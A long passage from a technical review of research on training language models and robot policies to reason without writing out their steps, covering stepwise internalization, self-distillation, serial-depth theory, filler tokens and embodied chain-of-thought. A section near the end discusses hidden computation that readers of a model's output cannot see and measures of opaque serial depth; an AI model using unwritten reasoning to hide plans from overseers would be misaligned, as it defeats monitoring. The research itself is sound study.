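The multiplication result came from a network with only 117 million parameters and 12 layers. It answers about 11 times faster than the version that writes out its steps, with almost no loss of accuracy. For eleven-digit numbers, the method couldn't remove the whole trace, but removing part of it still gave more than 70% accuracy at four times the speed of the full trace.

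On school maths, the internalized models score between models trained only on answers and models that use a full trace. Mistral 7B recovered 13 of the 30 points between those two, while Phi-3 recovered only 3 of 46. The traces are short, with a median of about 20 tokens, so their length can't be the main obstacle. The variety of the problems is a more likely one.

The last column also helps explain why System 2 distillation failed, leaving a 70-billion-parameter model at 7%. Mistral 7B reached 38% when trained on answers alone, but it trained on 378,000 problems, about fifty times as many as System 2 distillation used. The models and data differ in other ways too, but having too few examples probably contributed to the failure.

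None of these tests measures how a model that has internalized its reasoning performs on unfamiliar inputs. On controlled tasks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy outside the training distribution fell as the model internalized more of the reasoning trace.

### Where the steps go

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a small model that had internalized its reasoning steps, to see how it multiplied. The two-layer model multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The same network trained only on answers scored below 1%.

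One way to multiply is column by column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4. Each digit of the answer requires its own set of products, and the middle digits of a long answer require the most.

The internalized model spreads this work over the text. As it reads the input, its first layer picks out pairs of digits to multiply and stores information about their products in the hidden states at various positions. When the model writes a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieves the information for that column from those positions. Bai and colleagues could also get a good estimate of each column's total, including the carry, from the model's hidden states. Their estimates were much worse for the model trained on answers alone.

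The written trace multiplies all of 12 by one digit at a time, whereas the network works with single pairs of digits, so the model seems to have learned a different arrangement of the calculation.

Written steps weren't essential for learning multiplication, either. Bai and colleagues trained another network without them but added a loss term that made it predict the running column totals, and it learned to multiply perfectly. The model trained on answers alone got the first and last digits right but never learned the middle ones. It had enough capacity, since a network of the same size can do the whole calculation, but it never found the method because it lacked guidance about intermediate values. Written steps are one way to provide that guidance.

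### Matching a copy that can see the trace

Stepwise internalization trains the model on fixed text in which every earlier token is correct, but in use the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Masked self-distillation, the method of Kalwar and colleagues, instead trains the model on text it writes itself. It uses two copies of one model, a teacher in thinking mode and a student in no-think mode.

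1. The teacher solves each training problem with a full reasoning trace, and the researchers keep only the problems it gets right.
2. They choose a fraction α of the trace to mask, always counting from the beginning.
3. The teacher gets the problem and the masked part of the trace. The student gets only the problem.
4. The student writes a response. At each token, training pushes the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights never change.

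The loss is

L = E [ Σ_t D_KL( π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, z_≤k, y_<t) ) ]

Here π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, x is the problem, y_<t is what the student has written so far, and z_≤k is the masked part of the trace. E is the average over problems and over responses sampled from the student. This is the reverse KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first.

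If α is 1, the teacher gets a complete trace and predicts the solution next, so the student learns to go straight to the solution. If α is 0.5, the teacher gets the first half of the trace and predicts the second half, so the student learns to start in the middle. If α is 0, neither copy gets any of the trace, so this is a useful control.

Kalwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on school maths and on graph colouring, where the task was to colour ten connected points.

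| Qwen3-4B | School maths | Tokens | Graph colouring | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (thinking) | 94.2% | 2,332 | 91.9% | 6,185 |
| Untrained student (no-think) | 86.1% | 258 | 29.2% | 1,576 |
| Nothing masked (α = 0) | 93.5% | 1,061 | 92.3% | 6,369 |
| 30% masked | 92.7% | 1,961 | 95.8% | 4,112 |
| 50% masked | 92.8% | 1,536 | 97.0% | 3,772 |
| 70% masked | 92.9% | 1,124 | 97.5% | 3,274 |
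| Fully masked (α = 1) | 91.4% | 302 | 11.5% | 67 |

On school maths, a student trained with full masking scores within three points of the teacher using about an eighth as many tokens. But its replies are longer than they were before training, and the "solution" it learned to write still contains visible working, so the training mostly taught it to write a better short solution.

This improvement didn't extend to harder maths. On AIME 2025, the fully masked student scored 17.8%, against 18.9% before training and 61.1% for the teacher, but its token use fell from 5,552 to 1,609.

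A solution to a graph-colouring puzzle is a list of points and their colours, which takes up nearly all of the 67 tokens, so this is true answer-only inference. Accuracy fell to 11.5%. The untrained student scored higher, but it had about 1,500 more tokens to work with.

As a comparison, Kalwar and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on the teacher's final colourings, with no reasoning, and it solved 88.7% of the puzzles in 68 tokens. So a model can learn to colour graphs of this kind directly, which casts doubt on their conclusion that fully internalizing the reasoning is "not feasible" for graph colouring. But the skill was narrow. The model scored 11.4% and 26.2% on two sets of harder graphs, and 0% on school maths, where it kept generating text until it hit the length limit. The ordinary fine-tuning also lasted for 30,000 steps, compared with 200 for the masked self-distillation,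 so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Starting in the middle

The partly masked students beat their teacher on graph colouring while writing a third to a half fewer tokens. On the two harder sets of graphs, the 70% version scored 79.5% and 88.3%, against 45.4% and 62.1% for the teacher. The masking itself seems to have helped, because a control with the same training but nothing masked scored close to the teacher on all three sets. This control matters because the teacher had no extra training on these puzzles.

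The traces of these students read as if their beginnings were missing. Kalwar and colleagues had another model judge whether each trace from the larger Qwen3-8B began abruptly. It flagged 94% of traces from the 30% version, all of those from the 50% and 70% versions, and none of the teacher's. They take this as a sign that the student has internalized the missing part.

The printed examples, all for the same graph, are more mixed. The 30% and 50% versions start mid-calculation, get confused, then return to the first point and colour the graph step by step in writing. If the early work had moved into the weights, they shouldn't have needed to repeat it. They may have learned what the middle of a trace looks like without learning the work that leads up to it. The 70% version is more impressive. Its opening lines assign colours to eight points without explanation, and seven of those colours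 match its final answer, which is correct.

### Training for an early stop

A model can also learn to cope with however much reasoning it has time for. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, again use two copies of a model, but here the student can see part of the trace. The teacher writes a full trace r and an answer y. The researchers cut the trace off at a random point, which can be anywhere from its first token to its last, and give the student the shortened version r̄. The student learns to give the teacher's answer anyway, by minimising

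L = D_KL( p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄) )

The loss covers only the answer tokens, so training does not directly reward shorter reasoning. In testing, the model writes its own reasoning up to a fixed limit and then has to answer.

| Reasoning limit (Qwen3-4B, GSM8K) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| 128 tokens | 26.3% | 63.5% |
| 256 tokens | 54.7% | 86.3% |
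| 512 tokens | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| 8,192 tokens | 94.5% | 93.6% |

The gains are largest when the token limit allows a few lines of reasoning but less than the model's usual amount. The test allowed up to 200 further tokens for the answer, where the model could have continued reasoning. The low scores at the 32-token limit suggest that it did little of this. They also show that the training helped little when the model had almost no reasoning trace.

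The trained models wrote shorter traces even without a limit, which can be a drawback on harder problems. On Dolci Math, where the original model reasons at greater length, Silvestri and Cetin found that accuracy at the longest limit fell from 34.2% to 24.2%. (Robot researchers vary the amount of reasoning more crudely, with reasoning dropout, which leaves the whole trace out of some training examples.)

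### Learning when to think

Some questions need a long trace and others need none, so a fixed amount of reasoning will always be wrong for some of them. When2Think, the method of Shim and colleagues, teaches a model when to think through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a response is

reward = V · (1 + λδ) − a

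V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and δ sets the size of a bonus for efficiency. The value a is the original model's success rate on that problem, scaled so that its maximum is about 0.9. A correct direct answer earns the whole bonus (λ = 1). After thinking, the bonus shrinks with the number of tokens written, n, compared with the original model's average for the problem, τ:

λ = exp( −a · n / τ )

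A correct response of average length keeps about 41% of the bonus on a problem that the original model always solves, and about 90% on one that it solves 10% of the time (a = 0.1). Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus substantially on easy problems and very little on hard ones. During training, the software selects thinking and direct answering half the time each, so that the model doesn't come to rely on thinking before it has tried direct answers often enough.

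Shim and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On MATH-500, the trained model reasoned before answering on about 20% of its attempts at the easiest problems and more than 70% at the hardest. On AIME 2024, the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while it used 27.9% fewer tokens.

The choice between modes can't explain the AIME result, because the model used its thinking mode on every problem. A version with no option to answer directly did about as well, at 57%. DeepScaleR, which another group trained on the same problems with more standard reinforcement learning, reached 58% with fewer tokens than When2Think. Direct answers were more useful on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems. The full version averaged 1,052 tokens there and the thinking-only version averaged 1,652, while their accuracy differed by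 about one point.

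## Which computations can a model absorb, and which need written steps?

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, but Phi-3, which is more than thirty times larger, lost over half its accuracy on school maths when Deng and colleagues removed its written steps. A failure like Phi-3's has two possible explanations. The network may be unable to compute the answer in one forward pass with any choice of weights, in which case only a deeper network or written steps will help. Or suitable weights may exist but training doesn't find them, in which case better training examples may be enough.

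### How many steps fit in one forward pass

A transformer updates its hidden states layer by layer. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, using only results from the layer below. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the steps must happen in successive layers, so a 12-layer network can do only about 12 of them, however long the input is.

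Writing a token lifts this limit. The token is fed back in as input, so the next pass can use all the layers again to build on that result. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the values that the next gate needs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a trace adds little power if its length grows logarithmically with the input length, but adds substantial power on sequential problems if it grows linearly.

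Some long calculations don't need many steps in a row. For example, a network can combine a whole list of numbers at once to find the remainder when their sum is divided by 7, because their order doesn't matter. Following five cups through a series of shuffles is harder, because each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the last one. Li and colleagues trained transformers on both kinds of task. Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Even networks with few layers learned the task when they wrote out the steps.

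A trace also gives the model more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another set of networks to predict the intermediate arrangements but never fed those arrangements back in as input. These networks did worse than the ones that wrote a trace, especially when they had few layers. So the written steps helped the model when it ran, as well as during training.

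The proof that a network cannot combine shuffles without a written trace depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits. It also concerns inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. For an input of a given length, a network with enough layers can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand shuffles. A network that fails to learn the task may therefore still have enough layers to do it.

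### When training misses a solution

The small network that Bai and colleagues analyzed, for example, learned multiplication only with guidance about the intermediate values, and adding layers did not replace that guidance. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone got about 80% of the individual digits right but almost never the whole product.

Unlike the same network trained only on answers, the network that had internalized its steps also represented digits in a regular pattern. In its last layer, the hidden states for the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. Moving around the prism corresponds to adding a fixed amount and keeping only the last digit, which is useful for computing the digits of a product.

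*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the problem is written. In a single line of text, the digits that must be multiplied can be far apart. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network repeats a local step many times, so it isn't an example of answering in one pass, but the result does suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the format and not from multiplication itself.

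### Counting with remainders

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a task in which both the written steps and a shortcut are easy to describe. Their strict definition of internalization requires the faster network to match the slow procedure on every input. Their looser definition requires only nearly the same average error on inputs of a particular kind. A network can easily meet the looser definition and fail the strict one.

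Their main task was to simulate a semiautomaton, a device with a current state and a rule for updating it after each input. One example is a counter that adds each input to its state and keeps the remainder. With modulus 5 (also called order 5), a starting state of 0 and the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2, it goes through these states:

| Input | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
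| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5, remainder 0 | 0 |

A full trace lists all four states. The shortcut adds the inputs to get 10 and takes the remainder once, which also gives 0.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs. The networks learned easily when they wrote every state, but failed when they trained only on the final state. When the researchers gradually removed the written states from the training examples, starting with the earliest, many networks learned to give the final state directly, and most of the others did no better than chance. In one comparison using moduli 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded. Memorization can't explain the successes, because with modulus 7 there are about 10²¹ possible sequences of 25 inputs and each network trained on only 6.4 million.

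Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers, making the shallower ones wider to keep the total number of parameters about the same. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often, and the 25-layer ones did poorly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if each written step became a layer, since a 25-step calculation would then suit a 25-layer network. Even some single-layer networks learned to count without a written trace. This suggests that they were combining many inputs at once instead of going through the states in order, though success rates alone can't show what happens inside a network.

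### Why prime numbers are harder

Internalization also worked less often for counters with moduli 11 and 13 than for those with moduli 14, 15 and 16, even though the counters with larger moduli have more states.

Addition with a modulus such as 15 can be split into smaller problems. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, a network can work out the remainders for 3 and 5 separately. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, and 4 is the only number below 15 that fits both. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer whose width depends on the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors can use this method to simulate a counter. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for a modulus of 15, but 13 for a modulus of 13.

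The researchers conjecture that training finds smaller solutions more easily. This fits the results for 14 and 15, but not for 16. Because 16 is itself a prime power, it should be harder than 13 by this measure, but it was easier. The theorem shows only that a compact solution exists, and they didn't check whether the trained networks use it.

### What the shortcut costs

The networks that had internalized their steps were much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the counters on sequences in which every input value was equally likely, then tested them on sequences with mostly large values. Networks that wrote out every state performed almost as well as before, but far fewer of the internalized ones did. In two runs they followed in detail, with moduli 3 and 4, accuracy on these sequences fell as more steps disappeared from the trace.

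The larger totals in the test may explain why. When the modulus is 5, 25 inputs add up to about 50 on average in training and about 80 in the test. A network that writes each state adds only two numbers below 5 at a time, so the larger total doesn't affect it, but a network that adds everything first needs the right remainder for totals that were very rare in training. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the network has to learn a remainder operation over many inputs at once and can't learn it robustly from evenly mixed sequences. Extra layers improved these results for modulus 2 but didn't solve the problem for 3 or 5.

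Gradual removal may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of trace lengths from the start, with a token in each prompt that set the length of the reply. They could answer directly or write the full trace on request. When writing the full trace, they handled unfamiliar sequences better than networks whose steps had been removed in stages, which had lost much of this ability. This is a good reason for developers to keep some complete traces in the training data.

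### A case where success is provable

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization works for sparse parity, a problem that is very hard to learn directly. The input is a string of d bits, but only k of them affect the answer, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the input has six bits, and only the second, third and fifth matter. For the input 1 1 0 1 1 0, those bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. The trace gives the running answer after each relevant bit: 1, 1, 0.

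Learning this from answers alone is hard because a nearly correct guess about which bits matter does no better than any other wrong guess. If the guess is wrong by even one bit, its predictions match the correct answers exactly half the time. Training normally works by making small changes that slightly improve the results, but here the results don't improve until the guess is exactly right. With 20 bits of which 9 matter, there are 167,960 possible sets. The formal result applies to learners that use only approximate averages over their examples, which is a common model of training by gradients. It doesn't apply to ordinary algebra, which can find the relevant bits quickly if the examples contain no errors.

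The trace breaks the search into small parts. Its first token copies one relevant bit, which is easy to find. After training on the full trace, the network has to predict the second running answer without writing the first. It has already found one of the two bits it needs, so it only has to find the other. Each later stage adds one more bit.

The transformer in the proof has a single layer, and its direct answer reduces to

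f(x) = σ( w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d )

Here x₁ to x_d are the input bits, w₁ to w_d are the weights the network learns, and σ is a fixed function that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. After training, the weight is −1 for each relevant bit and 0 for the others. In the example, the sum is −2, so the output is 0.

According to the theorem, a network trained on enough examples will very probably first learn to write the whole trace correctly and, after the last stage of training, will answer every possible input correctly without writing the trace. The time needed grows only polynomially in d.

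This network is much simpler than a language model. It has one attention head, which weighs bits by position, not content, and the training procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage, though training also worked without rounding in an experiment with 20 bits. More importantly, the function σ already computes whether a sum is odd or even, so the network only has to learn which bits to add. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason the proof guarantees correct answers on all inputs while their trained counters failed on unfamiliar ones. The theorem also assumes that someone who knows the relevant bits has written the traces. It doesn't cover counters that have to learn arithmetic, or problems in ordinary language.

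### Shortcuts in arithmetic problems

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied problems closer to school arithmetic. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to give direct answers to chains of equations such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. All arithmetic was modulo 23, and the training problems had one to five steps.

When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model answered every five-step problem correctly. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, which it had never seen in training. Lin and colleagues replaced hidden states and measured the effect on the answer. They found that the model computed a result at the end of each equation and used it for the next equation in higher layers. The shallow counters apparently didn't carry their steps up through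 the layers in this way.

Training with the equations in random order lowered accuracy on five-step problems to about 40%, and the model did much worse when an equation subtracted a variable. In the example above, the model can ignore the variables and chain the numbers together as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. This stops working if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the signs of the 6 and the 2 have to change. On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did. About a quarter of the steps in the training data subtracted a variable, so the model had plenty of examples.

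Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in large language models from 2024. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% if two of the equations subtracted a variable. It scored higher than that on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps predicted difficulty poorly.

Newer models can do far more arithmetic without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models problems with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of them with reasoning switched off. Its interface doesn't let experimenters begin the reply with "Answer:", so selection effects are harder to rule out than with some other models. The problems also weren't designed around subtracted variables, so the results don't show whether newer models still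 use the old shortcut.

### Meaningless tokens before the answer

A model can also have extra tokens without writing any reasoning in them. In filler-token experiments, researchers put the same sequence, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between every question and its answer, so the sequence contains no information about the solution.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in 2023 a team led by Tamera Lanham replaced a commercial model's reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with specially designed training. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt found that many recent models do better with meaningless filler text, including on maths problems, without any such training. In follow-up work on questions that required three linked facts, counting to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Google's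 Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
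| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

The gains from filler dots are consistent with the limit on serial steps. Each dot has its own column of hidden states, which the network can use for parallel calculations that the final position then reads. But unlike a written intermediate result, a dot feeds no information back into the network, so filler doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps.

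Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states at the filler positions into the words or numbers they most resembled. On questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?", the first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

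They also copied the hidden states at the filler positions from one question into another. On questions that added a number to a fact, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The hidden states therefore affect the model's answer but rarely determine it alone.

The model's calculation over the dots looked different from its written reasoning. On the chains of equations, the intermediate values appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as in a direct answer, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof that the two calculations differ.

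Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped the open model Qwen3-235B with multiplication even when they prevented the filler positions from reading any earlier text, so the gain couldn't have come from those positions working on the problem. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, for example. The effect also varies between models. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's scores from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, but it didn't clearly help GLM-5 or Qwen3-235B. Further training of Qwen3-235B didn't produce a lasting benefit.

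### How much can happen without readable text

Filler experiments show that a model can do useful intermediate work that a person can't find by reading its output, though someone with access to the hidden states may be able to. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values for 82% to 94% of the questions that the models had answered correctly. Their method needed no correct answers for training, and they used another language model to interpret the results. However, they chose tasks whose intermediate values were single numbers or names, and a plan or an intention might be much harder to read.

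The number of layers still limits how long this unwritten work can be. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a readable step, and computes upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Models have improved faster when they can write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, measures tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has taken about twice as long to double as the length of software task they can complete with it. The two trends are based on different tasks, but they diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes most of the progress since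 then to written reasoning.

That limit depends on how developers build their models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), also from Redwood, finds that a related measure has grown slowly in open models, mostly in line with their number of layers. Designs that reason in hidden states instead of words could increase it greatly.

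## What do robots keep when they act without their reasoning?

Most robot tasks involve less calculation than the problems in the last section. To put a mushroom in a pot, a robot arm mostly has to find both objects and move accurately between them. Writing out reasoning first still makes robots better at such tasks, but it slows them down, so researchers have tried to find out how much of the benefit depends on writing it out.

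Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They then train it to produce movements, using recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven tokens. Six of them set how far the gripper moves and turns, and the last opens or closes it. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model runs again.

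### Writing a plan before every movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write a reasoning trace before it chose each movement. The trace covers the robot's position and surroundings as well as its plan, hence "embodied". For the mushroom, it might look like this:

> Task: put the mushroom in the pot.
> Plan: move to the mushroom, grasp it, move to the pot, release it.
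> Subtask: the gripper is holding the mushroom, so move to the pot.
> Move: the pot is to the right, so move right.
> Gripper: [112, 87]
> Objects: mushroom [104, 80, 125, 101], pot [170, 92, 221, 140]

The numbers are positions in the camera image. Each object has four, which mark the corners of a box around it.

The demonstrations came without written reasoning, so Zawalski and colleagues used software to add it. One model described each scene and another drew boxes around the objects. A program worked out the "move" line from where the arm went over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini then used the instruction, scene description and movements to write a plan, a subtask for each step and short explanations. Labelling all 2.5 million steps of Bridge V2, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, took seven days.

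Gemini generated the explanations in the training data after a human operator had made the movements, without access to the operator's reasons. The explanations are therefore post hoc, like the rationales that Xu and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues used for language models. The robot, however, learns to write this text before it moves.

It raised the success rate from 44% to 66% from a familiar camera angle, and from 30% to 64% from an unfamiliar one. A version that reasoned only about subtasks, with no boxes or positions, scored 48% from both angles.

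People could also correct the robot by changing its trace. When someone gave a conversational correction, such as "the cup is tall", ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit it, and the robot continued from there. On the hardest tasks, one correction per attempt raised the robot's success rate from 32% to 80%.

Zawalski and colleagues warn that a robot could still write one plan and carry out another. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gives stronger evidence that written reasoning can steer a robot's movement, using a different policy, DeepThinkVLA. The experimenters corrupted the robot's instruction, then replaced its reasoning trace with the one it writes for the correct instruction. On tasks where only the language reveals the goal, this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. But a robot that relies on its trace when it has one can still manage without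 it if trained differently.

The main drawback of producing a reasoning trace is that it slows the robot down, because the output grows from 7 tokens per movement to about 350. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) measured about 1 to 1.2 actions per second with a trace and 3 to 4 without. These figures understate the slowdown, because the reasoning robot had a faster processor and specially optimised code. On the same hardware as the other robot, without the optimisation, it managed only 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second.

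### Three explanations for the benefit

A robot that writes traces differs from an ordinary VLA in two ways, since it has learned from extra text and it also produces that text before moving. Chen and colleagues considered three reasons why this might help:

- **Better representations.** Learning to write about objects and movements may give the model more useful hidden states, even if it later writes nothing.
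- **An easier learning order.** The model may first learn to turn "move right" into motor commands, then learn to choose the movement from the image.
- **More computation.** Extra tokens give the network more room to work, whatever the tokens contain.

The researchers trained a different variant of the robot to test each explanation. To test whether reasoning helps by improving the model's representations, they used *reasoning pre-training*, in which the model first learns to write traces and later learns to choose actions, and *co-training*, in which it learns both at once from separate examples. Neither method puts an action after a trace in the same example.

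*Reasoning dropout* puts the trace before the action but leaves out a random number of the trace's parts during training, sometimes all of them. This trains the model to act without a trace, so in use it can start directly from the word "ACTION:".

The test of the learning-order explanation used *scaffolding*, which is the same as dropout except that the model reads the traces but never learns to write them. The test of the extra-computation explanation replaced the trace with "thinking tokens", a row of 50 to 350 dots in training and 100, 200 or 300 in use.

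Chen and colleagues tested all of these on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They also made two harder versions, one with the objects in new positions and one with unrelated objects added. The averages below cover all three versions, with 13,500 attempts per policy (the thinking-token row combines the three lengths).

| Training method | In use | Original tasks | Average of all three | Change in average |
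|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | No trace | 82.0% | 67.4% | |
| Embodied chain of thought | Full trace | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Reasoning dropout | No trace | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Reasoning pre-training | No trace | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | No trace | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | No trace | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
| Thinking tokens | Dots | 79.4% | 63.7% | −3.8 |

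With dropout, the robot kept nearly all of the benefit without writing a trace. Scaffolding is the same as dropout except that the model doesn't learn to write the trace, and it gained six points less. Co-training teaches the model to write traces but never pairs them with actions in the same example, and it gained seven points less. The best result therefore came from learning to write the trace and to act on it together.

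Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained model learns the two skills in largely separate parts of the network. A pre-trained model can already reason when it starts learning actions, so it may build on that skill. They didn't look inside the networks to check. Pre-training also used 100,000 extra training steps, though some of their policies did almost as well with half the usual number.

The dots made the robot worse, whereas filler tokens help some large language models. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulated robot, which ran on a small model with 1 billion parameters, wasn't short of computing capacity. But the dots only partly test the third explanation because, unlike a written trace, they don't let a network carry out more steps in a row. The dropout robot did as well without those extra steps on LIBERO-90, which is better evidence that they aren't needed there.

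### Where the trace still helped

LIBERO-90 is a narrow test because it uses the same 90 instructions in training and testing, and the plan for each task varies so little that a model can memorize it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a real robot arm with more varied tasks, using OpenVLA and the Bridge data, and this time generating the reasoning trace at test time helped.

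| Real-robot tasks | Full trace | Dropout, no trace | Pre-training, no trace | Ordinary VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 77.5% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 50.5% |
| Put an object somewhere high up | 58.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet | 66.7% | 22.2% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Move one vegetable to the left or right of another | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Without its trace, the dropout robot mainly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. In one example, the arm ran into a raised platform and the pot on top of it, while the robot with a trace lifted the arm high enough to clear them. In two other examples, the object to grasp was unfamiliar, and the robot picked it up correctly only after drawing a box around it in the trace.

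The model had no such trouble with "left" and "right", which it had many chances to learn because they appear often in the training instructions. Each row is based on roughly ten attempts per policy, and even the overall figures have standard errors of four to five points. The 17-point gap between the first two columns is still large enough to take seriously.

For the "dropout" robot, Chen and colleagues used the model Zawalski and colleagues had already released. They noticed that many of the Bridge examples it was trained on had no trace, so it could already act without one. The first two columns are therefore a useful test of switching the trace off, but a weak test of dropout as a training method. Dropout may have done poorly against pre-training partly because the traces were missing by accident.

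Chen and colleagues recommend the full trace when success matters most, dropout for narrow sets of tasks, and pre-training for varied ones.

### What the trace should contain

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and others, examined the parts of the trace separately. The researchers labelled 978,743 robot trajectories, about 2,600 hours, from five public collections. Their traces include descriptions such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open" and point paths, which mark where the gripper will travel in the camera image.

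They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to write different parts of the trace before acting, then tested them on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a model that wrote no trace. That model scored 19.0% when trained on the benchmark's own examples and 25.2% with earlier training on Bridge.

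| Contents of the trace | Benchmark examples only | With Bridge | With Bridge and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Point path | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Everything | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Goals and plans didn't help by themselves, but movements and point paths did. This is less surprising because software derives the movement and path labels from where the demonstrator's arm went next, so they are simplified versions of the correct action. A model that has learned to write "move left 4 cm" has already learned much of what it needs to choose the motor commands. This part of the trace hardly counts as reasoning, since it doesn't include a reason for going left.

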